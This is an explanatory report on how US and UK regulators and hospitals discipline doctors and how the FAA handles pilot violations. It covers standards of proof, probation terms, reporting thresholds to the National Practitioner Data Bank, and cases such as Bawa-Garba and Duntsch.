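In 1979 California's medical board charged Dr Marvin Ettinger with incompetence and gross negligence. In 1981 it ordered a one-year suspension, but stayed it and put him on probation instead. The hearing panel had decided the case on a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the charges were more likely true than not. An appeal court reversed the decision in 1982, holding that the board needed "clear and convincing proof to a reasonable certainty" (*Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance*, FindLaw).

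If a panel thinks there is a 65% chance that a surgeon ignored obvious signs of internal bleeding, the board wins under the lower standard but probably loses under the higher one.

The court reasoned that California already required the higher standard for lawyers and estate agents, and that it would be odd to protect doctors less. Its other main reason was that a doctor who loses a licence loses the whole profession, whereas someone dismissed from a state job can look for another. The court added that such proceedings are meant to protect the public, not to punish. This arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because if the aim is to protect patients, wrongly clearing a dangerous doctor is as much of a failure as wrongly restricting a safe one.

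Medical boards in 41 other states and territories generally use a lower standard of proof than California's, according to a legislative analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 815*. The bill would have lowered California's standard for most cases, but the state Assembly removed that provision in 2023 after fierce opposition from the doctors' lobby, Gutierrez (2023) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers pass reforms to doctor discipline cases, giving patients a voice*. California does require less proof to revoke the licence of someone already on probation, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Court of Appeal Chips Away at Constitutional Rights of Professional Licensees*.

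### Settlement, order and probation

A doctor who receives an accusation can negotiate a settlement or contest the charges before an administrative law judge, who proposes a decision. A panel of board members then adopts or rejects the settlement or proposal. If the doctor does not respond, the board can decide by default. A doctor who loses can ask the board to reconsider and can then go to court.

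The Medical Board of California's *Manual of Model Disciplinary Orders and Disciplinary Guidelines* (2016) recommends a range of penalties for each offence. For gross negligence, repeated negligence or incompetence, the range runs from a stayed revocation with five years' probation to actual revocation. A stayed revocation, like a stayed suspension, lets the doctor keep working unless he or she breaks the board's conditions. The guidelines are not binding, but any departure from them in a judge's decision or a settlement has to be explained.

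Many probation conditions restrict a doctor's practice to protect patients. The board can forbid a named procedure, and the doctor must then tell patients about the ban. It can also forbid solo practice, or require the doctor to pay for a monitor. The monitor is another doctor in the same field, with no personal or business ties to the one on probation, who checks the records and reports to the board every three months. A doctor who cannot find an acceptable monitor within 60 days must stop practising until one is in place.

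The manual recommends harsher treatment for dishonesty than for poor care. Its suggested terms for gross negligence include courses, monitoring and limits on practice, but no period of actual suspension. For dishonesty in patient care, the minimum is a one-year suspension and seven years' probation. "Early acceptance of responsibility" can also justify a lighter outcome. These rules give a doctor under investigation good reason to be honest, but they give much less reason to a doctor whose error nobody has noticed. Gutierrez recounts that the board let some doctors keep seeing patients even after accusing them of hiding significant errors.

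### Getting a licence back

A doctor who completes probation gets a full licence back. After revocation, or surrender during an investigation, the doctor has to petition for reinstatement. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) gives a minimum wait of five years if the cause was unprofessional conduct and one year if it was illness. The board can shorten the five years to three in its original order. The doctor needs recommendations from two other doctors. The panel or judge can consider the original offence and the doctor's efforts at rehabilitation, professional ability and reputation for honesty. Doctors who lost their licences for sexual misconduct with a patient can never get them back.

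The one-year wait after illness makes sense as protection, since it gives the doctor time to recover. The five-year wait is harder to explain that way, because a doctor who retrained intensively might be safe after two years and another might still be unsafe after ten. According to the Medical Board of California, the wait was three years for orders made before 2024, and the increase was presumably not because doctors had begun to take longer to reform. A fixed minimum looks more like a sanction, despite what the court in Ettinger's case said about the purpose of the proceedings.

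California's medical board reinstates few licences. It granted four petitions and denied one in 2024–25, and granted two and denied seven the year before.

### How rare is revocation?

The Pennsylvania figures come from the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026), and the North Carolina figures come from the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*. The Pennsylvania column covers five years, and the other columns each cover one year.

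| | Pennsylvania, 2021–25 | California, 2024–25 | North Carolina, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload | 18,447 cases closed | 9,707 complaints received | 3,938 cases opened |
| Revocations | 17 | 38 | 10 |
| Surrenders | 108 | 88 | 7 |
| Suspensions (not stayed) | 102 | 6, all with probation | 19 |
| Probation, conditions or limits | 87 on probation | 122 on probation without suspension | 66 with conditions or limits |
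| Reprimands | 125 | 98 | 36 |
| Reinstatements granted | 143 | 4 | 1 without conditions |

Pennsylvania revoked one licence for every 1,085 cases it closed. It reinstated more licences than it revoked and suspended combined, so some of the reinstated doctors must have lost their licences before 2021 or in another way, such as by surrender. Over an earlier decade, the California board received nearly 90,000 complaints and revoked 439 licences, according to the Los Angeles Times analysis that Gutierrez describes.

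Counting only revocations understates how many doctors lose their licences. Some doctors in all three states surrendered theirs, and in California and Pennsylvania surrenders far outnumbered revocations. Revocations and surrenders together came to about 8 for every 10,000 licences in force in California, and about 3 in North Carolina. These rates are only roughly comparable, because North Carolina's total includes physician assistants and trainees. Even so, California's demanding standard of proof has not made it unusually reluctant to take licences away, at least compared with North Carolina.

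States also differ in how much they do privately. In 2025, North Carolina sent 459 private letters of concern, about twice its 230 adverse public actions. A private letter lets a board warn a doctor without a public penalty, which is closer to coaching, but patients cannot find out about it.

These numbers are poor evidence of how often doctors make serious errors or how lenient boards are. A complaint does not establish that a doctor made an error, and many patients never learn that an error harmed them. California also closes complaints for very different reasons. For 2024–25, the Medical Board of California's *Board Enforcement Data* (2025) lists 1,489 complaints closed because there was no violation, 1,586 because the board had no jurisdiction, 1,601 because there was insufficient evidence, and 1,439 because the person who complained did not respond.

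A medical board can close a complaint for lack of evidence even if the care was poor. Angela Contreras complained that a surgeon had left gauze inside her brother, and sent the board records in which a second surgeon described finding part of a surgical pad. After nearly a year, the board told her in a form letter that it could not meet its burden of proof. California's board must now offer an interview before it closes a complaint about quality of care, and its staff had conducted 1,331 interviews by June 2026.

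Not all revocations concern error. Only 10 of California's 38 in 2024–25 were for gross negligence or incompetence, and others followed fraud, crime, illness or sexual misconduct. The number of revocations is also a poor guide to the number of complaints. In 2025–26 complaints rose by 24%, to 12,047, while revocations rose to 40. A contested case takes about three years, so most of those 40 probably began with much older complaints.

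North Carolina's figures come closest to showing how often doctors report themselves. The main allegation in 257 of its new cases was an issue the licensee had self-reported. However, 251 of the year's cases came from information on licence renewals and 128 from licence applications, so many of the self-reports may have been answers to questions on a form. The board does not say how many were errors that nobody else would have discovered.

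### The UK test of current impairment

A UK tribunal hearing a case against a doctor first decides what happened, then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired, and only then what to do about it. The focus on current fitness should favour a doctor who made a bad mistake years ago and has since learned from it. The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba showed how difficult the test is to apply when a patient has died.

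Bawa-Garba was a junior doctor specialising in paediatrics at Leicester Royal Infirmary. In February 2011 she had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, according to the media summary of the Court of Appeal's *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018). Jack Adcock, a six-year-old in her care, died of sepsis on the day he was admitted. She had failed to recognise how ill he was, but the hospital was also short of staff, and a computer failure had delayed test results. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of manslaughter by gross negligence, and the judge gave her a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years.

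In June 2017 a tribunal found Dr Bawa-Garba's fitness to practise impaired and suspended her for 12 months. The General Medical Council, the UK regulator, thought this too lenient and appealed against its own tribunal's decision, asking for erasure, the UK equivalent of revocation. The High Court agreed in January 2018, holding that the tribunal had not given proper weight to the jury's verdict of gross negligence manslaughter. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, as Hill Dickinson's *Dr Bawa-Garba erasure from medical register following gross negligence manslaughter conviction overturned* recounts.

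The central issue in the judgment, which the law firm Kingsley Napley quotes, was how to treat a doctor convicted of this crime who "does not present a continuing risk to patients". The regulator argued largely that the public might lose trust in the profession if it kept her after a jury had found her conduct "truly exceptionally bad", the standard for the crime.

In *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that the jury had to decide whether Dr Bawa-Garba's past conduct was criminal, while the tribunal had to decide what protecting the public required in future. The tribunal had to accept her conviction, but it could also take into account the hospital's failings and her good record before and since. The conviction did not automatically require the tribunal to remove her from the medical register.

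The court's decision resembles just culture in one respect, because the death did not settle the outcome. But the court considered more than patient protection. If Bawa-Garba posed no continuing risk, protecting patients would hardly require suspending her for a year. The suspension makes more sense as a way to mark how serious the failures were and maintain public confidence, so a tribunal can find a doctor "impaired now" even if it considers her safe. A tribunal allowed Bawa-Garba to return to work under conditions in 2019. Many doctors were alarmed by the prosecution itself and feared that honest notes about their own mistakes could be used against them.

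### Does past trouble predict future trouble?

Boards that base decisions on future risk need to know how well a doctor's record predicts it. Bismark and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of Doctors at Risk of Recurrent Complaints*, analysed all 18,907 formal complaints that patients made about doctors to Australian health ombudsmen over 11 years. Three per cent of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter. Doctors with more previous complaints tended to receive another sooner. A doctor's estimated risk of a further complaint within two years ranged from under 10% to over 80%.

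Malpractice claims in the United States are similarly concentrated among a small number of doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the claims.

Some concentration is inevitable, since most doctors had no paid claims and anyone with two was already in that 1%. But if the claims had been spread randomly among the country's doctors, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7% of the claims. Specialty explains part of the difference, because neurosurgeons attract far more claims than psychiatrists. After the researchers adjusted for specialty and other factors, doctors with three paid claims were still about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one.

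These results justify a closer look at doctors with several complaints or claims, but not automatic removal. Doctors with three paid claims had a 24% chance of another within two years, so about three quarters did not have one. Complaints and claims also depend on things other than quality of care, such as how many patients a doctor treats, how risky those patients are and how well the doctor talks to them.

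In *Sanctions and Recidivism*, Grant and Alfred (2007) used national records of US board actions and found that doctors sanctioned between 1994 and 1998 were much more likely than others to be sanctioned between 1999 and 2002. In California, a third of the doctors who lost their licences through revocation or surrender in 2024–25 had violated probation. Other licensees complete probation successfully, as 27 did in the second quarter of 2026.

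None of this shows whether discipline changes how doctors behave. Doctors on probation may already have been more dangerous, and boards watch them more closely, so they would probably have more recorded violations even if probation worked well. A fairer comparison would be between doctors who committed similar violations but received different orders, perhaps because they practised in states with different standards of proof.

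*Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2019) tracked about 480,000 US doctors and found that those with more claims were more likely to stop practising, although most carried on. They were no more likely to move to another area. But doctors with five or more claims had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice as doctors with none, and colleagues are less likely to notice errors there. California can forbid solo practice as a term of probation, but only after it has proved a case or the doctor has agreed to a settlement.

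## How do hospitals restrict a doctor's privileges, and why do they often avoid it?

A hospital can cancel a surgeon's next operation, while a medical board may take three years to decide whether the surgeon is dangerous. The hospital also holds the records, and its staff see the surgeon work. Yet about 45% of US hospitals had never reported an action against a doctor's privileges to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in its first 33 years, according to Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023). Some probably never had cause to, but others dealt with doctors without taking any reportable action.

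### One operation at a time

Because privileges cover particular kinds of care, a hospital can withdraw some and leave others in place. If several of a general surgeon's pancreas patients bleed badly, the hospital can withdraw the privilege to operate on the pancreas but still let the surgeon repair hernias.

HRSA's *Clinical Privileges Webinar Reporting Scenario* (2022), a training exercise from the federal agency that runs the Data Bank, shows how specific a restriction can be. A fictional Dr Y has altered electronic patient profiles without examining the patients and has seemed drunk at work, and reviewers also find weaknesses in his surgery. The hospital suspends him, then bars him from a list of complex operations for two months but lets him do simpler surgery. It also permanently bars him from deleting patient profiles and from writing them without a supervisor's approval.

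Restrictions like these work best when the problem is confined to one kind of task. A ban on complex surgery does not protect Dr Y's hernia patients when he comes to work drunk again three days after his return.

### The steps from monitoring to revocation

Hospitals set their own procedures, within limits. The steps below draw on NPDB guidance and on *Veterans Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, on five Veterans Health Administration (VHA) hospitals.

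| Step | What happens | Does the hospital report it to the Data Bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | The hospital checks all its doctors against the same measures | No |
| Focused review | Reviewers examine one doctor's work because of a specific concern | No, but it may have to report a doctor who resigns during the review |
| Proctoring | A colleague watches, approves or later checks the doctor's procedures | Yes, if the doctor cannot proceed without the proctor for more than 30 days |
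| Voluntary agreement | The doctor agrees to stop some or all procedures | Only if the doctor is under investigation or agrees in order to avoid one |
| Summary suspension | A hospital official stops the doctor at once | Yes, if it lasts more than 30 days |
| Investigation | A committee gathers evidence and recommends what to do | No |
| Hearing | The doctor contests the recommendation | No |
| Final action | The hospital restores, limits or revokes the privileges | Yes, if it restricts the doctor for more than 30 days |

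A hospital does not have to take these steps in order. Under VHA policy, managers should first ask whether patients would be in imminent danger if the doctor kept practicing. If so, they should suspend some or all of the doctor's privileges and then review the care. If not, they can let the doctor keep working under a focused review, with the length of monitoring and the required improvements set in advance. VHA hospitals can also have three outside clinicians, usually from the same specialty, judge a sample of the doctor's past cases.

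Hospital lawyers often prefer a voluntary agreement to a suspension. The law firm HortySpringer (2026) answered a question about a surgeon who returned from a skiing accident with a concussion, behaved differently and had two serious surgical complications in a week. The hospital's medical leaders wanted to suspend him, purely to keep patients safe. The firm advised asking him not to operate until a doctor had assessed him. It warned that a suspension "sounds punitive" whatever its purpose, and that it triggers hearings and reporting duties.

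That seems good advice for an injured surgeon who cooperates, because he stops operating just as quickly and has less reason to hide his symptoms. But the same method can conceal a dangerous doctor. Thomas Byrne, an obstetrician and gynaecologist, lost his New York licence in 1991, when officials there called him an "imminent danger". In 2005 the medical director of a small Oklahoma hospital told him to stop performing one type of hysterectomy after injuries to patients. The director's letter described the privilege as one "which you have voluntarily denied yourself". Gothamist found that the hospital did not have to report the restriction, because the letter called it voluntary and the director had made only an "informal investigation". Byrne soon resigned, and by 2007 he was practising in New Mexico.

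The Data Bank's current guidance treats any targeted inquiry into one doctor's competence or conduct as an investigation, whatever the hospital calls it. If the doctor gives up privileges during the inquiry, the hospital must report it, even if the doctor didn't know about the inquiry. A hospital can still avoid a report by asking the doctor to give up privileges before it begins an inquiry.

### What the 1986 Act protects

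Doctors who judge a colleague risk being sued by that colleague. Levine and Wolfe, in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, recount that Congress worried about this, particularly because damages under antitrust law can be tripled. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 therefore protects reviewers and hospitals from having to pay damages. The text from the GPO, the US Government Publishing Office, sets four conditions. The reviewers must act:

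1. in the reasonable belief that they are furthering good health care;
2. after a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
3. after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances; and
4. in the reasonable belief that those facts justify the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met all four conditions, so a doctor who sues has to show that they probably did not. The Act also describes a hearing that will satisfy the third condition. The doctor gets at least 30 days to request it and at least 30 days' notice of the date, and can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Nobody on the panel may be in direct economic competition with the doctor. A hospital that departs from this model doesn't automatically lose its protection.

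The Act makes two exceptions for urgent cases. A hospital can suspend a doctor for up to 14 days, without these procedures, while it investigates whether it needs to take further action. If two patients of one surgeon develop the same rare infection in a week, the hospital can use those 14 days to examine the records before accusing anyone. It can also suspend a doctor immediately, with no fixed time limit, if waiting might put someone's health in imminent danger, as long as notice and a hearing (or other adequate procedures) follow.

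In return for the protection, Congress wanted hospitals to warn one another. The Act led to the Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Patients cannot look up a doctor in it. Hospitals must search it when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years after that, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. They must also send the state medical board a copy of any report they make about a doctor's privileges.

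### Twenty-nine days or thirty-one

Suppose two surgeons at different hospitals make the same mistake in the same kind of operation. Each hospital suspends its surgeon on June 1 while it reviews earlier cases. One suspension lasts 29 days and the other 31.

| Date | 29-day suspension | 31-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The surgeon stops operating | The surgeon stops operating |
| June 14 | The Act's 14-day investigative allowance ends | The Act's 14-day investigative allowance ends |
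| June 29 | The suspension ends | The review continues |
| June 30 | The surgeon returns to work | Day 30: the hospital still has nothing to report |
| July 1 | The surgeon is operating | Day 31: the hospital must report the suspension |
| July 2 | The surgeon is operating | The surgeon returns to work |
| The next job application | The new hospital finds no record of the suspension | The new hospital reads that the surgeon was suspended, and why |

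The surgeons made the same error and present the same danger, but one of them has a record that may follow him for the rest of his career because of two extra days. A hospital that has not finished its review by June 28 must either let a surgeon operate before it knows whether he is safe, or wait and damage the reputation of someone who may have done nothing wrong.

Thirty days is often too short for a careful review. VHA guidance suggests finishing a suspension and the review of past cases within that time, but of the 23 reviews GAO examined that followed a suspension, hospitals had completed only two within 30 days. A hearing takes longer still, because the Act's model procedure requires 30 days' notice of the date. Unless the doctor waives that notice, the hospital will normally have to report the suspension before the hearing, even if the doctor requests one on the first day. If the hospital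 later vacates the suspension, it must void the report.

The NPDB has closed some of the ways around the threshold. It counts the days on which the doctor could not practise freely, regardless of what the hospital wrote in its order or how long it expected the restriction to last. The count continues even if the doctor goes on leave the day after a suspension begins, according to NPDB's *Q&A*. A hospital also cannot avoid reporting by ending a suspension on day 29 and then requiring a proctor in the operating room for two months, because that is also a restriction. It could instead have a colleague read the surgeon's records after each operation, which it does not have to report. So the rule can encourage a hospital to review records afterwards rather than require a proctor who might stop an error.

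The case of Christopher Duntsch shows what can happen when a hospital lets a surgeon return too soon. In February 2012, Duntsch, a neurosurgeon at Baylor Regional Medical Center in Plano, Texas, operated on a friend, Jerry Summers. Afterwards, Summers could not move from the neck down. ProPublica reported that the hospital kept Duntsch from operating for about three weeks, then let him return to relatively minor procedures. His first patient after he returned, Kellie Martin, bled to death.

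Hospital officials later testified that they had let Duntsch return before finishing their review because he had cooperated and they did not want to interfere with his practice, according to the Dallas television station WFAA. On April 18 the reviewers concluded that he had caused Summers's injuries and Martin's death. He resigned two days later with a letter, negotiated by his lawyer, that read, "All areas of concern with regard to Christopher D. Duntsch have been closed." He kept operating at other hospitals until 2013. A jury later convicted him of injuring a patient, and he is serving a life sentence.

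According to ProPublica, the hospital did not have to report Duntsch to the Data Bank because his leave had lasted less than 31 days and he left voluntarily. The second reason is debatable, because the Data Bank also requires a report when a doctor resigns in return for the hospital taking no action, though outsiders would find such a bargain hard to prove. The officials' reported testimony does not show that they had the 30-day limit in mind when they let him return. Other hospitals have cited the limit explicitly. In 2004, another Oklahoma hospital suspended Byrne and then wrote to him that it had nothing to report because it had resolved the matter within 30 days.

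It is unclear how often hospitals shorten suspensions to stay under the 30-day reporting threshold. Of the 36 summary suspensions GAO found at the five VHA hospitals, 25 lasted more than 30 days, eight did not, and the records did not show the length of the other three. These figures do not suggest widespread avoidance, but VHA hospitals have less to gain by ending a suspension early because they report only after a final action. Data on the exact length of suspensions at private hospitals would be better evidence. If hospitals were avoiding the threshold, many suspensions would end just before day 31 and few just after it.

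### How much do hospitals leave unreported?

Before the Data Bank opened, the US Public Health Service expected hospitals to send about 5,000 reports a year, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Levine and Wolfe found that hospitals had sent an average of 650 a year. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never sent a report. HHS OIG found that about 75% of hospitals reported nothing between September 1990 and the end of 1993. Around 2020, 238 of 662 Texas hospitals had ever reported a doctor, according to WFAA.

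The early forecasts may have been wrong, and a hospital that has never reported anyone has not necessarily broken the law. Hospitals averaged about two reports each over 17 years, so about 15% would have had none by chance, even if all were the same size and equally diligent. Hospitals also vary in size, and Singh found in *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?* that the odds of reporting were about nine times as high for hospitals with at least 400 beds as for those with fewer than 100. A large hospital has more doctors, so it would report more often even if it were no stricter.

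Audits of individual cases are better evidence, because auditors can see what a hospital knew. In 2017 GAO reported that five VHA hospitals had failed to report eight of the nine clinicians they should have reported to the Data Bank. Its 2026 review found that, of 104 clinicians about whom someone had raised concerns, there were seven whom hospitals had never begun considering whether to report to the Data Bank or a state board. In another case, a hospital used an administrative suspension, which is meant for matters such as a long illness, for a clinician whose care was in doubt. The clinician resigned during the investigation, and the hospital did not consider a report because it had labeled the suspension administrative. Staff blamed misread policies, turnover and a lack of training, so some failures may have been ordinary mistakes. Neither review used a representative sample, and private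 hospitals may behave differently.

Levine and Wolfe describe a 1994 study of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest. Twenty per cent of the hospitals said that since the Data Bank opened, they had used measures that did not require a report more often. Thirteen per cent had increased monitoring and 12% had required more education instead of restricting privileges. Seven per cent had more doctors resign or surrender privileges, and 5% imposed more penalties shorter than 31 days. The most common changes are hard to condemn, since a doctor who made an honest mistake may need extra training. The study could not show how many of these doctors should have been stopped from working.

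Penalties for hospitals seem to make a difference. A later study compared states that impose large fines for failing to report to state authorities with states that impose none. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, it found that those in the strict states were 40% more likely to have made at least one report to the federal Data Bank over five years. Doctors are unlikely to be more dangerous merely because their state fines hospitals, so some hospitals in the lenient states were probably leaving out cases that they could have reported. (States that choose to impose fines may also be stricter in other ways.)

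The federal penalty is much weaker in practice. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years, but none had lost it by November 2008. An official told WFAA around 2020 that there had been no formal investigations, hearings or sanctions, and that the Data Bank had no power to fine hospitals. Hospital administrators now have to attest that they have submitted every reportable action. This may catch hospitals that forgot to report, but it will do little about one that ended a suspension on day 29, since that hospital can sign truthfully.

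Hospitals' failure to report doctors matters because the reports that medical boards do receive are unusually useful. In Arizona, 17% of hospital reports led to discipline in 1995, compared with 2% of complaints from all sources. One likely reason is that hospitals report only their strongest cases. If they reported many more, a larger share would probably be weak.

### Do doctors protect their colleagues?

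One explanation for the low numbers is that doctors don't like to punish one another. In a survey that Levine and Wolfe cite, 96% of doctors agreed that they should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, yet 45% of those who had encountered such a colleague admitted that they had not done so. These doctors may have doubted their own judgement or thought that someone else would act, but the gap between what doctors said they should do and what they did is large.

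Hospitals also have financial reasons to ignore problems with a doctor. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart doctors performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002, according to a study of evidence from an FBI raid. One of them brought in so much money that he could block peer review. State inspectors noticed in 1999 that the hospital was not regularly reviewing its heart surgery. The national accrediting body noticed the same failure but accredited the hospital for another three years.

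Providence, a hospital chain, admitted that it placed two neurosurgeons in Walla Walla, Washington, on leave and then let them resign without reporting either of them to the Data Bank or the state, according to Policy & Medicine's *DOJ Reaches $22.7 Million Settlement with Providence Over Medically Unnecessary Neurosurgery Procedures*. The hospital's former medical director of neurosurgery filed the lawsuit that began the case, so at least one colleague was willing to speak up.

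Hospitals sometimes say they fear lawsuits from the doctors they report. The fear has some basis, because the Act's immunity from damages does not stop a doctor from suing, and a hospital can spend years in court before it wins. HortySpringer mentions litigation over temporary privileges that a hospital withdrew in 2012, which ended only in 2019. Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen went too far when he called the fear "unwarranted and irrational", although a federal survey of court cases in 1996 found that the immunity had protected peer review in the vast majority of them.

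Hospitals may also avoid reporting doctors for a less selfish reason. Levine and Wolfe describe a suggestion that hospitals committed to continuous improvement may see reporting an individual doctor as punitive and counterproductive. A just culture could increase this reluctance if managers took it to mean they should never restrict anyone who had acted in good faith.

### When reviewers act in bad faith

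Some doctors make the opposite complaint, that colleagues use peer review to get rid of a competitor or a critic. This happened to Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, who turned down a partnership at the local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in a review that threatened his hospital privileges, and he resigned before it finished. A jury awarded him $650,000 in antitrust damages, which the trial judge tripled, and the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

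Those events took place before the 1986 Act, which makes such a case much harder for a doctor to win. In *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems*, a jury awarded a Dallas cardiologist more than $360 million, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 2008. The court held that the Act's test is whether the reviewers' beliefs were objectively reasonable, and that their motives are irrelevant. A good argument for this rule is that a rival may be right that a surgeon is dangerous. But the rule also makes hospitals' success in court poor evidence that their reviews are honest, because reviewers who acted out of spite will usually win too if they had reasonable grounds and followed a fair procedure.

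Doctors usually have their best chance of clearing their names inside the hospital. In *Jenkins v. Methodist Hospitals of Dallas*, a hearing panel unanimously disagreed with a doctor's summary suspension, and the report to the Data Bank was voided. Christen Hoedt, an orthopaedic surgeon in Tennessee, took a different route, described in *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt University* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. His hospital suspended him on March 17, 2022, the day after a patient died unexpectedly, citing his infection rate and surgical technique. Two weeks later, a committee recommended revoking his privileges permanently. He asked for a hearing, which the hospital scheduled for September.

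Hoedt and the hospital settled just before the hearing. He agreed to work under a proctor and then resign, and the hospital restored his privileges on October 2. He argued that the hospital should therefore void its reports. The government and the court disagreed, because the hospital had lifted his suspension but never found it unjustified. The government checks only whether a report was required and accurately describes what the hospital did and why, not whether the hospital was right about the doctor or followed a fair procedure. So nobody outside the hospital ever ruled on whether Hoedt's patients had too many infections. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the hospital acted in bad faith, but this kind of appeal would not have revealed it.

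Another court took a similar view in December 2025, when a Maryland surgeon challenged a report that he had let his privileges expire while under investigation. The Data Bank did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025). In *Doe v. Rodgers* (2023), a petition to the Supreme Court argued that this system is unconstitutional because a private hospital's report can shut a doctor out of the profession without due process. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so it did not rule on that argument.

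No one seems to have measured how many reviews are malicious. The low number of reports suggests that hospitals more often do too little than too much, but it doesn't show which doctors get reported. A hospital could protect a surgeon who brings in millions and be ruthless with one who competes with the head of department or complains about staffing. In both cases, colleagues with an interest in the result decide largely in confidence.

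Outside reviewers would help with both problems, since they have less reason to protect a colleague or ruin a rival. VHA hospitals already use three of them for a review of past cases. But managers told GAO they struggle to find clinicians with the right expertise and enough time, partly because the work does not count towards a reviewer's productivity targets. Waiting for reviewers also makes a suspension more likely to run past 30 days.

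## When does the US aviation regulator retrain a pilot, and when does it take the certificate?

When the FAA learns that a pilot may have broken a rule, one of its own inspectors investigates, so the pilot is not judged by colleagues or competitors. The inspector can arrange training or send the case to the agency's lawyers, who may suspend or revoke the certificate. The choice depends partly on what the pilot was thinking at the time and partly on how the pilot behaves afterwards.

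Before 2015, inspectors had less freedom and could settle a violation informally only if it met a list of conditions and posed little risk, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), an audit of the policy that replaced this system. Officials in three of the seven field offices the auditors interviewed said the old procedure had pushed them towards enforcement. The new policy, which the FAA now calls the Compliance Program, encourages inspectors to correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

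### "Willing and able"

Under Order 2150.3C, the FAA's enforcement manual, inspectors have three kinds of response. The mildest is a compliance action, such as counselling, retraining or a change to a company's procedures. An administrative action is more serious and is either a warning notice or a letter recording what the person has agreed to correct and by when. Legal enforcement is the most serious and includes fines and action against a certificate.

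A compliance action is open only to someone who is both "willing and able" to comply. Pilots can show that they are willing by acknowledging responsibility, sharing information openly so that the FAA can find the cause, and promptly correcting the problem or agreeing to a plan for doing so. They can show that they are able if they have:

- the money, time and staff to make the correction;
- the data, equipment and facilities they need to follow the rules; and
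- the knowledge and skill that the certificate requires, or the capacity to acquire them through training.

The first two conditions matter mostly to companies. A private pilot usually counts as able if some lessons would fix the problem.

The test of willingness concerns what the pilot does after the error, whereas Reason's decision tree and Marx's categories mainly concern the error itself. A pilot who makes a blameless slip and then refuses to discuss it can face enforcement. The FAA has a fair argument for this, since someone who won't admit a problem is unlikely to correct it. But a pilot who sincerely believes that the controller was wrong may look just as uncooperative. The manual leaves inspectors some discretion here, because it describes ways a person "may" demonstrate willingness without making them a checklist.

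A compliance action is not a finding that the pilot violated a rule, but the inspector keeps a record of it, and the FAA will consider it if the pilot breaks another rule. The inspector must also document the cause of the event and confirm that the pilot has completed the correction. If a pilot agrees to five hours of instruction and never turns up, the inspector must recommend legal enforcement for the original violation. If the pilot completes the instruction and it doesn't help, more training may be appropriate.

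### When the inspector must call the lawyers

Some cases must go to the FAA's lawyers however cooperative the pilot is. The manual lists five grounds:

1. **Intentional conduct.** The person knew that the act was against the rules and did it anyway.
2. **Reckless conduct.** The person showed "gross disregard for or deliberate indifference to safety".
3. **Uncompleted correction.** The person did not complete the corrective action to the FAA's satisfaction.
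4. **Unacceptable risk.** The conduct created a high risk, and the director of the FAA office responsible decides that nothing milder would be enough.
5. **A legal requirement.** A statute or regulation demands enforcement. For example, the FAA has to revoke the certificate of a pilot who knowingly lets an unlicensed person take the controls in an attempt to set a record.

The first ground makes the FAA stricter than Marx. If a pilot knowingly skipped a required check, believing that it made no difference to safety, Marx would coach the pilot, but the FAA's inspector has to refer the case because the pilot knew about the rule.

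The lawyers can still decide not to proceed. In unusual cases, the inspector's office can also take administrative action instead on any of the first four grounds, but a senior official must first explain to the lawyers in writing why enforcement would do no good.

Inspectors have more discretion over repeated violations. They are supposed to consider a progressive response, in which they try correction again if the first attempt missed the cause and move to enforcement if the person seems unwilling or unable to fix the problem. But they must always refer violations involving intentionally falsified safety data to the lawyers. Other inaccurate data can be handled through training, which is a sensible distinction because the system depends on honest records.

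### Re-examination

Sometimes an error raises doubt about whether a pilot can fly safely at all. For example, a pilot might land so badly that the plane bounces off the runway, and then be unable to explain to the inspector what went wrong. Federal law allows the FAA to re-examine any certificate holder to settle a question about competence. The pilot doesn't have to be at fault, so re-examination is among the most purely protective measures in aviation law.

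If the pilot lacks skill, the inspector can arrange training without involving the lawyers, provided that the pilot meets the required standard when flying. If the pilot seems to lack "care, judgment, and responsibility", the inspector has to refer the case. This makes some sense, because an instructor can teach crosswind landings more easily than honesty. However, the boundary depends heavily on the inspector's opinion of the pilot's character.

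### What the FAA can do to a certificate

The lawyers can choose among several measures.

| Measure | When the FAA uses it | How the pilot gets back to flying |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length suspension | To punish a violation and deter others | Wait until it ends |
| Deferred suspension | To encourage a pilot to correct the problem | Complete the correction on time and lose no flying days, though the violation stays on record |
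| Indefinite suspension | When it doubts that the pilot is qualified, or when the pilot withholds required cooperation | Meet the stated condition, such as passing a re-examination |
| Revocation | When it concludes that the pilot is not qualified | Usually wait a year, then qualify for a new certificate |

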